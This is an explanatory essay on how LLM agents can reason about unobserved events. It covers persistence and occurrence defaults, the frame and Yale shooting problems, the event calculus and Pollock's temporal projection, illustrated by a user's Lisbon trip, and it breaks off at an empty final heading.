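# How an AI agent should update its beliefs about events it did not observe

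## The problem: what to believe when a planned event's date has passed

People often base beliefs about the present on events that nobody has reported to them. Someone whose friend left for a week's holiday two weeks ago assumes the friend is back at work, even without hearing from them. Working out what is true at a later time from earlier facts and the events since then is called *temporal projection*. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of reasoning among the first problems studied in artificial intelligence and describes a 1969 article by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes as the seminal one. Temporal projection is now a practical problem for agents built on large language models (LLMs), which talk with users, keep notes and carry out tasks, sometimes over weeks or months.

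Suppose a user writes to an AI agent from an airport on 10 June: "Just parked here, flying to Lisbon, back on the 17th." The user's next message, on 1 July, asks for help with a spreadsheet formula and doesn't mention the trip. The agent can help with the formula without knowing where the user is. But if the user then asks for somewhere to eat tonight, or where the sunglasses they usually keep in the car might be, the agent has to work out where the user or the car is now.

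It is sensible to assume that a fact has stayed the same unless there is reason to think something changed it. People rely on this *persistence default* whenever they walk back to a parked car, which is also the stock example in the literature. Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* describes someone in an office who infers that their car is in the parking lot because they left it there that morning. Under this rule, the user is still in Lisbon and the car is still at the airport. It is also sensible to assume that people mostly do what they have arranged to do. An *expected event* is one that the agent has reason to think will happen but has not observed, and the *occurrence default* is to assume that it happened unless there is reason to think it did not. Under this rule, the user and the car have both been at home since 17 June.

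The agent has observed neither state of affairs, and it has to assume some events whichever answer it gives. The user was last reported at the departure airport, and no one would conclude that they have been standing there for three weeks. So even the "nothing changed" answer depends on an unobserved outward flight. The "plan carried out" answer depends on more than the plan, since the user mentioned coming back but not driving home. The dispute is over how many events to assume.

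### Events, fluents and where beliefs come from

An *event* is something that happens at a time and can change facts, such as a flight or a payment. A *fluent* is a fact that can be true at one time and false at another, such as a car being in a garage. McDermott (1982) explains in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* why an event can't be defined by the fluents it changes. If John runs around a track three times, the only fact that changes is how tired he is, and four laps would have tired him about as much.

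The same is true of the Lisbon trip. If the user flew out and came back as planned, user and car are both at home on 1 July. They are also both there if the airline cancelled the outward flight and the user drove home on 10 June. An agent can therefore find a restaurant near the user without knowing whether the trip took place, but it needs to know that before asking "How was Lisbon?"

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, one important way to sort beliefs is by their source. An *observation* is information the agent gets from the world itself. For an LLM agent, this is usually a tool's output, such as a flight-status page or a payment service's reply. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call an observation reliable when it matches the actual state of the system, a condition they need because sensors can be faulty.

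*Testimony* is what the agent learns from a speaker's say-so, a phrase from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Philosophers disagree over whether testimony can justify a belief on its own or only through perception, memory and inference. An agent's designer can leave that open and ask what the speaker was in a position to know. "Just parked here" reports something the user had done a minute earlier. "Back on the 17th" sounds just as firm, but the user said it on 10 June, so it reports an intention rather than something anyone had seen happen.

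The agent has to infer the rest, and even an agent with cameras has to infer a great deal. *Perceptual Reasoning* describes perception as supplying "momentary snapshots of scattered nooks and crannies", which the agent has to join into a picture of the world by reasoning about both persistence and change. In the Lisbon case the agent has two snapshots three weeks apart, and the later one shows nothing of the trip.

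### Defaults and withdrawn conclusions

A *default* is a rule for what to conclude when nothing stands in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the general form: in the presence of premises A, and in the absence of premises B, conclude C. In that form the two rules look like this:

- **Persistence default.** In the presence of a report that the car was at the airport on 10 June, and in the absence of any reason to think that something moved it, conclude that it is still there.
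- **Occurrence default.** In the presence of a plan to return on 17 June, a date now past, and in the absence of any reason to think that the return fell through, conclude that the user returned.

New information can block a default through its "in the absence of" clause, and the two defaults interact there. The form of the rules does not settle whether an unconfirmed plan to come home counts as a reason to think that the car has moved. If it does, the persistence default no longer applies to the car. If only a reported event counts, the agent keeps believing the car is at the airport until somebody mentions driving it.

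An agent that reasons by default must be ready to withdraw its conclusions. In classical logic, which logicians designed with mathematics in mind, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. If a set of premises T implies B, then T together with any further premise A still implies B. In *nonmonotonic reasoning*, a new premise can force the withdrawal of an earlier conclusion. McDermott gives the example of someone who assumes dinner will be ready at 6:00 and forms expectations about the evening. If the power fails at 5:30, those expectations have to change, even if the cook made no mistake.

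In the encyclopedia's example, an earthquake, a meteor strike or a highway accident could ruin a plan to get to the airport, and a reasonable traveller ignores the first two and often the accident as well. Besides improbability, the entry lists the effort of further deliberation and mere cognitive laziness as motives for ignoring a possibility, and adds that probably no one has managed to disentangle these motives. The motive matters for agents. One agent may assume the return flight took place because such flights rarely fail, and another because checking would have taken an extra tool call. Both store the same sentence, though the first agent's deserves more trust because it had the better reason.

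The "Nixon diamond" is a standard example in logic of conflicting defaults. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes two styles of response. A sceptical reasoner draws neither conclusion. A credulous reasoner accepts each as permissible and may then choose between them on other grounds, such as what a course of action requires. On 1 July, a sceptical agent would have no view about where the user is, which is safe but tiresome if it means asking every time. A credulous agent would have two candidate answers and need a reason to pick one. But the agent has more to go on than the two generalisations in the Nixon example. It knows that the planned date passed two weeks ago and that people who leave a car at an airport usually go back for it.

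### Three questions behind "is the trip over?"

*Has the date passed?* The agent needs today's date and the date of the event, which it may have to work out. For example, "the 17th" means 17 June only because the user wrote on 10 June. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) gives the case of a user who talks on 28 May about a trip on 29 May, where a system that uses only the date of the conversation can file the trip under the wrong day. Once the agent has both dates, it can subtract one from the other. On 1 July, the return on 17 June is 14 days past.

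Once the date passes, whether the event happened is settled. In McDermott's logic, the future branches but there is only one past, even if it is unknown. On 12 June, nobody could have told the agent whether the user would return on the 17th. By 1 July, the user knows, and the agent could find out by asking.

The passing of a planned event's date does not show that the event happened. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical check-up booked for 6 May. The patient returns to the conversation on 5 June, and the record does not show whether she attended, missed or rescheduled it. The check-up's status is then *passed, outcome unknown*, and the paper tests whether agents treat it that way. That status is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes ChatGPT's memory changing from "going to Singapore" to "went" when a trip ends. Unless someone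 has mentioned the trip since, that change is based only on the date, which does not show that the trip took place. The Lisbon user may have extended the stay, fallen ill, or never boarded on 10 June.

An event can take place without having its usual effects. Researchers who study action and change split this into two problems. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition an action needs for its normal effect, such as everything that must be true for turning the ignition key to start a car. The *ramification problem* is how to account for indirect effects, such as a person's shirt moving into a room when the person walks in.

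When the user lands on 17 June, the suitcase comes along much as the shirt does, but moving the car takes a further event, the drive home. If the battery has gone flat, the user may take a taxi and leave the car at the airport. Neither default puts the user at home and the car at the airport when the agent applies it to both. Even if everything went to plan, the agent still has to carry "at home" forward from 17 June to 1 July, so it needs the persistence default again as soon as it has assumed that the event happened.

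### Why LLM agents meet the problem so often

People face these questions too, but they usually have more to go on. A colleague would have seen the user at work during those three weeks. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes an LLM as alternating between an active state, in which it generates a response, and a standby state, in which it waits for input in "temporal isolation". Some agents also run on a schedule to do background work, but they learn only what their tools return, so they learn nothing about a trip unless someone has connected a tool that provides information about it.

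A *memory record* is a note that the system stores in one conversation and reads in a later one. These notes are often dated. The prompt that *MemBuilder* (2026) uses for event memories requires a summary, a timestamp, details and an event type, with "plan" among the types. It defines the timestamp as the time when the event occurred. The date of a return planned for 17 June therefore goes in a field meant for events that have happened, and none of the four required fields records whether the user returned. A *stale record* is one that was true when written but no longer is. "The user is in Lisbon", written on 11 June, may well be stale by 1 July. "On 10 June the user planned to return on the 17th" can never go stale, but it doesn't show where the user is now.

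The expected event is often something the agent itself started. An agent submits a payment, schedules an email or starts a long file conversion, and the conversation ends before any result comes back. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call an action *purely ontic* when it acts on the world but gives the agent no feedback. After such an action, the agent believes exactly what it could have foreseen beforehand: "what you foresee is what you get". Their example is deleting a file, where foresight is usually good enough. They also model shutting down a computer, using an illustrative 0.9 probability that it turns off and 0.1 that it stays on. An agent that starts the shutdown and never checks has about as much information on the outcome as it has on an event it had no part in, such as the user's flight home.

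The agent may not know the date. A language model gets the date when the host system, the software around the model, writes it into the input, or when the model calls a clock tool. In its main experiments, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) attaches absolute timestamps to messages. A variant adds the time elapsed, for instance that two minutes have passed, so the host system does the calculation instead of the model. Without timestamps, elapsed times or a clock to call, the message of 1 July follows the message of 10 June in the agent's input with nothing to show that three weeks passed between them.

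An agent that handles the Lisbon message well first carries forward what it last knew and decides whether it may assume that the expected event happened. It then estimates the probability of that event, taking into account that it has heard nothing since. Next, it chooses whether to assume, check or ask. It records any assumption so that later readers won't mistake it for an observation, and it corrects the record when evidence arrives.

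## Step 1: carry forward what was last known

On 1 July the agent holds a note from 10 June, and it should usually go on believing nearly all of it. A user's name, employer and allergies have very probably not changed in three weeks, and an agent that dropped every fact nobody had recently repeated would have nothing to work with. McDermott remarks that the real world mostly doesn't change fast. A boulder at the bottom of a mountain will probably stay there for years, and people count on that when they plan to build a house on it.

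Logicians took more than twenty years to turn this habit into a rule a machine could follow. Most of their work concerns the effects of events, and much less of it helps an agent that doesn't know which events happened.

### The frame problem

The *situation calculus*, which McCarthy and Hayes introduced in their 1969 article, describes actions as moving the world through a series of situations. RESULT(e, s) stands for the situation that follows when event e happens in situation s. One can easily write an axiom by which John is awake after he wakes up. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, a 1986 paper from Yale, Hanks and McDermott ask whether John is still awake after he eats breakfast. Anyone would assume so, but a reasoner restricted to deduction can't conclude it, because no axiom rules out that breakfast sent him back to sleep.

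The modeller can add an axiom for breakfast, which will occasionally be false, but will then need others for everything else John does that morning. McCarthy and Hayes called these *frame axioms*, and the *frame problem* is how to avoid having to write them. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues estimate that their number is on the order of the number of fluents times the number of actions. With 100 of each, the modeller would need about 10,000 axioms, nearly all of them to record that an action leaves a fluent unchanged.

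McDermott pointed out in 1982 that the problem is worse outside the situation calculus, in which the world does not change between actions. In reality, almost anything could be happening in the meantime, so the reasoner has to infer what is true after an arbitrary stretch of time with incomplete information about what happened during it. The Lisbon agent is in that position on 1 July.

McDermott proposed giving each fact a lifetime. A boulder's location has a lifetime of decades, a sleeping cat's a few minutes, and an awake cat's a few seconds. He chose 24 hours for a stove burner that has been turned on, reasoning that by then someone would have turned it off or the house would have burned down. Within a fact's lifetime, the reasoner assumes it still holds unless there is information that it has stopped. After that, the reasoner treats the fact as unknown rather than false. Some of McDermott's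 colleagues wanted to drop lifetimes, because a burner that nobody touches stays on. He kept them because observers lose track of things they last saw long ago.

A belief's lifetime has to start at the observation. If merely believing the boulder to be in place started a new fifty-year lifetime, the belief would never expire, and neither would the belief about the cat. An agent makes the same mistake if it saves "the car is at the airport" again in every conversation with that day's date.

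### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy hoped to replace all the frame axioms with one default. A fact persists through an event unless it is *abnormal* with respect to that event, and the reasoner assumes no more abnormalities than the axioms force on it. The technique for keeping abnormalities to a minimum is called *circumscription*. Hanks and McDermott tested the idea on a very short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person who was alive at the start. T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s, and AB(f, e, s) means that f is abnormal with respect to event e in s. There are four axioms:

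1. T(ALIVE, S₀). The victim is alive in the first situation.
2. ∀s: T(LOADED, RESULT(LOAD, s)). After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. ∀s: T(LOADED, s) → AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, s) ∧ T(DEAD, RESULT(SHOOT, s)). If the gun is loaded, a shot kills the victim, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. ∀f, e, s: T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s)). A fact that is true and not abnormal with respect to an event is still true after it.

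WAIT stands for a period in which nothing of interest happens, and no axiom mentions it. The four situations are S₀ at the start, S₁ after the loading, S₂ after the wait and S₃ after the shot.

A history with no abnormalities at all is impossible. In such a history the gun would stay loaded through the wait, by axiom 4, and axiom 3 would then make ALIVE abnormal with respect to the shot. So every history that fits the axioms has at least one abnormality, and there are two ways to have exactly one:

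| | Expected history | Unexpected history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading (S₁) | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting (S₂) | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting (S₃) | dead | alive |
| The abnormality | ALIVE, with respect to SHOOT | LOADED, with respect to WAIT |
| Number of abnormalities | 1 | 1 |

In the unexpected history, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait. Circumscription cannot reject this history because it compares histories by set inclusion, discarding one only if another's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. Here each history has one abnormality, and the two differ, so neither set contains the other. The reasoner may conclude only what is true in both histories, which is that the victim was alive until the shot and either alive or dead afterwards.

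The two histories come from applying the same default in opposite directions. Going forward from S₀, the reasoner assumes that the gun stays loaded through the wait, and then has to accept that the victim dies. Going backward from S₃, the reasoner assumes that the victim survives the shot. By axiom 3, the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired, so it must have become unloaded during the wait.

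Hanks and McDermott found the same two histories in Reiter's default logic and in the nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent, and again with a different representation of time. McDermott had relied on such a logic in 1982, while warning that using it could mean dropping the wrong assumptions, and had trusted that logicians would "make it work". In the shooting story, two applications of a single default conflict, and everyone knows which answer is right. The Nixon diamond is different because the conflict is between two separate generalisations, and nobody expects logic to settle Nixon's views on war.

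The Lisbon example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent knows that the user landed on 17 June and went to the car park to drive home. Driving home takes the user and the car away from the airport, provided that the car is there. In the expected history, the car stays parked for a week, and then both the car and the user leave the airport. In another history, the car vanishes while the user is in Lisbon, so the user finds an empty space and is still at the airport. The second history has one abnormal change and the expected one has two. Comparing them by set inclusion again gives a tie, and simply counting the changes would favour the history in which the car vanishes.

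### Preferring that changes come late

Working backward produces the wrong history, so the obvious repair is to work forward, assuming persistence at the earliest moment first and letting abnormalities come as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott describe two versions of this approach. Yoav Shoham, who coined the phrase "chronologically minimal", built a logic around it. His logic yields a single preferred history for a restricted class of theories. Vladimir Lifschitz altered circumscription to minimise abnormalities one at a time, in an order the modeller can specify, with earlier ones first.

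Kautz gave a third version, in which a fact is "clipped" at the moment it becomes false. One history is at least as good as another if each of its clippings also occurs in the other, or if the other contains an earlier clipping that the first one lacks. In Kautz's version of the shooting example, the shot also empties the gun, so the expected history has two clippings and the unexpected history has one. The expected history is still better, because the gun becomes unloaded earlier in the unexpected one. The rule also correctly rejects the history in which the airport car vanishes midweek, even though that history has fewer changes.

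This repair assumes that the order of events in time matches their causal order. It often does, as Kautz explains. For example, a gun's being loaded can cause a death, but not the other way round. The repair also assumes that facts stay true forever unless something contradicts them. Hanks and McDermott concede that if several years had passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded.

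Kautz found another problem, which affects plans that have no date. Suppose the agent knows only that the user will collect the car eventually. For any history in which the user collects it on some day, the approach prefers one in which the user collects it a day later. So there is no best history unless the axioms name the unknown time. Kautz also saw that preferring late changes gives a poor explanation when a car is stolen, which the step on correcting records covers. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues cite other examples that the approach handles badly.

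Hanks and McDermott's more general complaint was that needing special axioms removes the original attraction of circumscription, which was that one simple, general device would yield the right conclusions. If the modeller must first work out that late changes are better and then write an axiom to get that result, the real theory is the preference for late changes, and the axiom only restates it.

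Other researchers look for causes instead of dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Hudson Turner that allows a history only if everything true in it has a cause. The effects of actions have causes, and a fact that persists counts as caused if it was caused before. If a gun unloads itself during a wait, the unloading has no cause, so the theory rules out that history. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report a similar shift across the field, from minimising change to removing histories with changes that no action caused.

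### Successor-state axioms

Ray Reiter's solution of 1991 needs no defaults at all. For each fluent, the modeller writes a single axiom with every condition under which the fluent is true after an action. For a fluent P, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the general form of such a *successor-state axiom*, where do(x, s) is the situation that results from action x in situation s:

∀s, x: P(do(x, s)) ↔ γ_P(x, s)

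In words, P is true after action x exactly when the condition γ_P holds of x and the situation before it. For the shooting story, the two axioms could look like this:

Loaded(do(x, s)) ↔ x = load ∨ Loaded(s)

Alive(do(x, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(x = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

After any action, the gun is loaded exactly when it was already loaded or the action loaded it. The victim is alive exactly when the victim was alive before and the action wasn't a shot from a loaded gun. To find out whether the victim survives, the reasoner works backward from the end, a procedure called *regression*. The victim is alive after the shot only if the gun was not loaded after the wait. The gun was loaded before the wait, and waiting doesn't change that, so it was still loaded afterward. The victim is therefore dead, and the history in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait now contradicts the axioms.

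The number of axioms now grows with the number of fluents instead of with fluents times actions. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, says this solves only the representational side of the frame problem. The inferential side remains because the agent must still establish at every step that the facts an action didn't change still hold.

Everything depends on the "exactly when". It commits the modeller to complete information about what can change each fluent. Here is an axiom for the car:

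CarAtAirport(do(x, s)) ↔ x = park there ∨ (CarAtAirport(s) ∧ x ≠ drive away)

Under this axiom, a tow truck can never move the car. The modeller can add towing and other events, but each new version still assumes that the list of causes is complete. Reiter described his approach as "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)" in the title of his article.

### The event calculus

The Lisbon agent needs more than Reiter's axioms provide. According to Brachman and Levesque (2005), this kind of situation calculus cannot express when an action takes place or represent hidden actions by outsiders. It also handles only hypothetical actions, so a modeller can describe what would be true if someone drove the car away, but cannot state that someone has driven it away or will.

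The *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, has a time line and a list of events on it. *Planning with Individuals and Relations*, a textbook chapter, gives its two central rules, in which R is a fact, E and E₁ are events, and the Ts are times:

holds(R, T) ← event(E, T₀) ∧ T₀ < T ∧ initiates(E, R, T₀) ∧ ∼clipped(R, T₀, T)

clipped(R, T₀, T) ← event(E₁, T₁) ∧ terminates(E₁, R, T₁) ∧ T₀ < T₁ ∧ T₁ < T

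Under the first rule, a fact holds at time T if an earlier event started it and nothing has clipped it since. Under the second rule, a fact is clipped between two times if an event that ends it took place between them. The sign ∼ is *negation as failure*, which means the reasoner treats "clipped" as false whenever it can't prove it true, and so assumes by default that the fact persists.

The user's first message gives the agent event(park, 10 June). The modeller supplies the general knowledge that parking at the airport initiates "the car is at the airport" and driving home terminates it. When the agent checks where the car is on 1 July, it finds the parking event and no later event that terminates the fact, so it concludes that the car is still at the airport. If someone adds event(drive home, 17 June) to the list, the clipping rule applies and the agent no longer draws that conclusion.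 The rules work correctly in both cases, but they don't determine whether the drive home is on the list.

The event calculus also handles much harder cases than a parked car. In *The Event Calculus Explained*, Shanahan applies it to indirect effects, actions with random outcomes, simultaneous actions and continuous change. His solution to the frame problem is essentially *predicate completion*, which means treating a list of known cases as the complete list. An agent that treats its list of events this way assumes that any event missing from the list did not happen, an assumption examined in the next step.

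The repairs all have axioms for what events do, such as that shots kill and driving moves cars, and a separate part of the story that gives the events that took place. By the 1990s, researchers could state the effects of a large set of actions compactly and get the right conclusions, but their examples usually gave the list of events from the start. Discussions of the shooting take for granted that someone loaded the gun, waited and fired, in that order. Kautz makes this condition part of the problem's definition, which is to infer that certain facts did not change, given that no relevant action occurred over a stretch of time.

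An agent that has heard nothing since 10 June doesn't have that premise. Nothing happens during WAIT by definition, but things can happen during three weeks of silence from a user. In the shooting story, it is absurd to suppose that the gun was unloaded during the wait, because the story includes no one who unloads it. If the gun had spent three weeks in a house full of people the agent couldn't see, the same supposition would be ordinary caution. Looking for causes doesn't help the agent either. The drive home would explain why the car is at home, but the agent doesn't know whether the user made it.

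### Pollock's principle

The philosopher John Pollock instead asked what counts as a good reason for a belief. He implemented his answer in OSCAR, a program that reasons with *defeasible* reasons, which support a conclusion until something defeats them. In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, he imagines a robot that has to read two meters and press a button according to which reading is higher. The robot can look at only one meter at a time, so when it turns to the second, it needs some basis for thinking that the first still reads what it did a moment ago. Otherwise it can't compare the two.

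Pollock argues that the robot could not learn from experience that meter readings are stable without already presuming stability. To find out whether a property lasts, an agent has to examine the same object at two different times, and it recognises the object largely by its visible properties. If all of those changed wildly, the agent could never tell which object was which, so it could not check whether any property had lasted. For example, an agent checking whether parked cars stay parked relies on their colours and number plates staying the same. Once it has the general presumption, it can refine it by learning that some properties last longer than others.

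Under John Pollock's principle of *temporal projection*, believing that P was true at one time is a defeasible reason to believe that P is true later. The reason weakens as the gap between the two times grows, by a fixed proportion per unit of time in OSCAR.

The weakening settles conflicts between observations. OSCAR sees that an object called Fred is red, later sees that Fred is blue, and later still has to state Fred's colour. If both observations were equally good reasons for a belief about the present, they would defeat each other and leave OSCAR with no belief about Fred's colour. Because the older reason has weakened more, OSCAR concludes that Fred is blue. In the Lisbon case, the note of 10 June would likewise outweigh a record from May of the car at the user's home.

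A reason can fail in two ways. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, such as a photograph of the car outside the user's house on 20 June. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. If the agent learns that a fact lasts longer or shorter than the general presumption implies, it drops the presumption and reasons from what it has learned. This probably applies to cars in long-stay airport car parks, which seldom stay much beyond their owners' return.

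### Facts that an agent can't carry forward

The principle doesn't work for every proposition. Pollock shows this with two unrelated propositions, P and Q, where P is true at a first time and false at a second. From P, the agent can infer "P or Q" at the first time, whatever Q is. If it may carry any truth forward, it can carry "P or Q" to a third time. It can also carry "not P" there from the second time, and that reason is stronger than the old reason for P because it is more recent. But "P or Q" and "not P" together imply Q, so the agent ends up believing Q without ever having had evidence for it.

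In the running example, the car is at the airport on 10 June, so "the car is at the airport or the user owns a boat" is true. On 18 June, say, the user mentions that the car is no longer there. An agent that carried forward both the "or" statement and the news that the car had left would conclude on 1 July that the user owns a boat. Its mistake is to treat the "or" statement as a fact that persists on its own. That statement was true only because the car was at the airport, so the agent should have dropped it on learning that the car had left.

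Pollock calls the propositions that an agent may carry forward *temporally projectible*. Disjunctions are not projectible, and neither are many negations. "Fred is not red" is really a disjunction, because it amounts to "Fred is blue or green or yellow", and so on. "Not alive" is projectible because it is the same as "dead". In OSCAR, Pollock allows simple statements, negations from a list of such two-way properties, and conjunctions of these. He admits that he has no general theory of projectibility and expects this stopgap to prove inadequate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the field also has no known systematic account of how to choose fluents, though the entry is confident that any such account would require them to be projectible.

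It is safer for an agent to store where the user was, and work out "not at home" from that each time, than to store "not at home" as a separate note. On 10 June, "the user is not at home" was true only because the user was at the airport. If the agent stored it separately and the user later mentioned having left Lisbon on the 17th, the agent would drop "in Lisbon" but keep "not at home", even though leaving Lisbon is the best sign so far that the user went home.

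### The parked car

"The car is at the airport" is a simple statement about a stable kind of thing, so it passes Pollock's test. On 12 June the default gives the right answer with no effort, because the user is in Lisbon and nobody else is likely to have moved the car. Asking where it is would annoy the user. The answer is just as good on 16 June.

The agent gets the same answer on 1 July, and without lifetimes or decay it would still get it on 1 December. The default treats this car like any other parked car, but the user left it at the airport for a trip with an end date. In a similar example from the Stanford entry, a $20 bill in a wallet will still be there after a trip to the shop, but one left on the shop's counter may not be. How long the agent can expect something to stay where it was left depends on the circumstances, which here include the words "back on the 17th".

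Letting reasons weaken over time doesn't correct the mistake. The note of 10 June is a weaker reason on 1 July than it was on 12 June, but in Pollock's system a weak reason still supports its conclusion if nothing opposes it and it remains strong enough to use. The only opposing reason is an older record of the car at home, which has weakened further. Preferring late changes makes the mistake worse, because an agent that was certain the user would collect the car some day, but didn't know when, would place the collection after 1 July.

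McDermott comes closest to a remedy. In his logic, a plan to remove the boulder five years from now ends its persistence at that point but not before. Applied to the car, this puts it at the airport until 17 June and gives no location after that, which is at least not wrong. But McDermott had in mind a problem solver that could move the boulder itself, and he explicitly set aside changes made by others. The agent has no control over the user's Lisbon plan, and the user never mentioned driving home. The agent therefore needs grounds for assuming that the user drove home before it can treat the drive as ending the car's stay at the airport.

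## Step 2: decide whether the expected event may be assumed

The event calculus leaves the user stuck in one place, as it did the car. If the agent learns that the outward flight landed, it concludes that the user is in Lisbon on 1 July, and would conclude the same for Christmas and for ten years later, because no event on its list takes them away. The words "back on the 17th" don't change this, because a plan is not an event. The return is missing from the list, so the agent concludes that it didn't happen.

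Logicians call this reasoning from missing data the *closed-world assumption*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a query about direct flights from Detroit to Bologna. If the system finds no such flight in its data, it answers that there is none, which is reliable as long as the database holds every flight. An agent's list of events holds only what somebody mentioned or a tool returned, and users seldom report that they have landed.

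The return flight is what Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call an *exogenous event*. Nature or another agent triggers it, and the reasoning agent doesn't know beforehand whether it will occur. To conclude that the user is home, the agent needs a rule that lets it add such an event to the list without a report that it happened.

### A default rule for scheduled events

The simplest rule is the occurrence default in the form that the Stanford entry calls a *normal default*, where the only thing that must be absent is the negation of the conclusion:

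In the presence of scheduled(E, T) and a present date later than T, and in the absence of ¬event(E, T), conclude event(E, T).

The rule lets the agent assume the return flight because the user scheduled it for 17 June, the date is now 1 July, and nothing the agent knows implies that the user did not fly. The agent therefore adds event(fly home, 17 June) to its list. This event ends "the user is in Lisbon" and starts "the user is at the home airport", but it does not place the user at home. If the agent treats the drive as a second expected event, it adds event(drive home, 17 June). The clipping rule then ends the car's stay at the airport, and persistence keeps the user and the car at home through 1 July.

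This works only if the agent applies its defaults in the right order. If it starts with persistence, it knows that the user was in Lisbon on 16 June and finds nothing to contradict their being there on 1 July, so it concludes that they are still there. Barring a second trip, that implies the user did not fly home on 17 June. The occurrence default applies only if that statement is absent, so it is now blocked. The two orders produce two different sets of conclusions, each internally consistent, much as in the Yale shooting problem, and default logic itself offers no way to choose between them.

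The choice is easy to justify, though, because the user would have been in Lisbon on 16 June whether or not the return went ahead on the 17th. Their being there is therefore no evidence against the return. An agent should settle its list of events before applying persistence. The event calculus has this order built in, because its persistence rule uses the list but doesn't change it.

### Triggered events and natural actions

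A schedule on its own is a crude trigger. If the airline cancelled the outward flight and the user drove home on 10 June, a rule that looks only at the schedule may still record a flight back from Lisbon. The event calculus allows *triggered events*, which occur when stated conditions hold, and the conditions can include where the user is:

event(fly home, T) ← scheduled(fly home, T) ∧ holds(in Lisbon, T) ∧ ∼prevented(fly home, T)

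Now a user who never reached Lisbon does not fly back from it. McCarthy's situation calculus later gained a similar device. In a paper on the SWI-Prolog website, McCarthy describes *occurrence axioms* of the form conditions(s) → occurs(e, s), and separates internal events, which have such axioms, from external events, which don't. The modeller decides whether the return flight is internal or external, and this determines whether the agent can ever conclude that it happened.

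In *Time, Concurrency, and Processes*, a chapter from 2001, Reiter describes the ordinary situation calculus as permissive, because an action can be possible without happening if the agent chooses not to perform it. Some natural events, however, must happen unless something prevents them. A falling ball must bounce when it reaches the floor, unless somebody catches it first. Reiter calls events like the bounce *natural actions* and builds this requirement into the definition of an executable history, meaning one that could really unfold. Suppose a history is executable so far, and c is the set of actions that happen next, all at the same moment. The longer history is executable only if c is possible, c doesn't take place earlier than the point the history has already reached, and c happens before any natural action left out of c is due. For example, if someone lets go of an object at time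 1, it starts falling at time 1, so a history in which it starts falling at time 2 is not executable.

In the trip example, the return flight's departure can be modelled as a natural action due on 17 June. If the history omits it and the next event is the user's message of 1 July, the last condition requires 1 July to come before 17 June. It doesn't, so the history is not executable. Every executable history that includes the message must also contain the departure, or something earlier that prevented it, such as a cancellation.

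The agent may then assume that the plane took off, but not that the user boarded, since on Reiter's account the user may withhold that action. It is debatable whether even the plane's departure is a natural action like the bouncing of a ball. In a 1997 contribution to the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change*, Reiter listed bus schedules as natural actions next to falling objects and colliding balls. But the 2001 chapter treats a coffee-delivery robot's timetable as an "idealized artifact" that a real robot is unlikely to meet exactly, and says the robot can detect the failure of its plan only by sensing. Treating a timetable as a law of nature is convenient for planning ahead, but an agent looking back on 1 July could often check whether the plane left.

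### Motivated action theory

*Why Things Go Wrong* (Morgenstern and Stein, 1988) and *Motivated Action Theory* (Stein and Morgenstern, 1989) start from the idea that actions happen only if something motivates them. An action is motivated in a given history if the known facts require it, or if a causal rule calls for it and the rule's trigger is itself motivated. Of the histories that fit what is known, the preferred ones have the fewest unmotivated actions, and the reasoner believes whatever is true in all of them. In the shooting story, the narrator reports the loading, the waiting and the shot, so all three are motivated. The gun can become unloaded during the wait only if somebody unloads it. Nothing motivates that action, so the victim dies in the preferred histories.

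For the Lisbon trip, assume again that the agent knows the outward flight landed, and give it two causal rules. The first is that someone who is in Lisbon on the date of a planned return flies home that day, unless a strike or similar event stops the flight. The second is that someone who lands where their car is parked drives it home, provided that the car starts. Three histories then compare as follows:

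| History | Unmotivated actions with the two rules | Unmotivated actions without them |
|---|---|---|
| The user flies home on 17 June and drives home | none | the flight and the drive |
| A strike stops the flight and the user stays in Lisbon | the strike | the strike |
| Nothing happens and the user stays in Lisbon | the first rule excludes this history | none |

With the rules, the agent believes that the user flew home. Without them, the preferred history is the one in which nothing happens, so the agent reaches the same conclusion as it did with the bare event calculus. Stein and Morgenstern, in their 1991 version, describe the preference as one for histories in which each situation leads causally to the next. The modeller must supply the step from "planned" to "did" as a causal rule, because the theory doesn't justify it. Once the rule is there, the theory gives good reasons not to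 assume an unexplained strike. Whether a plan leads to its execution reliably enough to justify a rule depends on how reliably flights run and people do what they planned.

The theory also has a gap for the drive home, because it counts unmotivated *actions* and a weak battery isn't an action. If the agent's description leaves open whether the battery was sound on 10 June, a history in which the user lands and the car won't start also has no unmotivated actions, so it ties with the expected one. The agent may then conclude that the user landed, but nothing about the car.

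### Obstacles nobody listed

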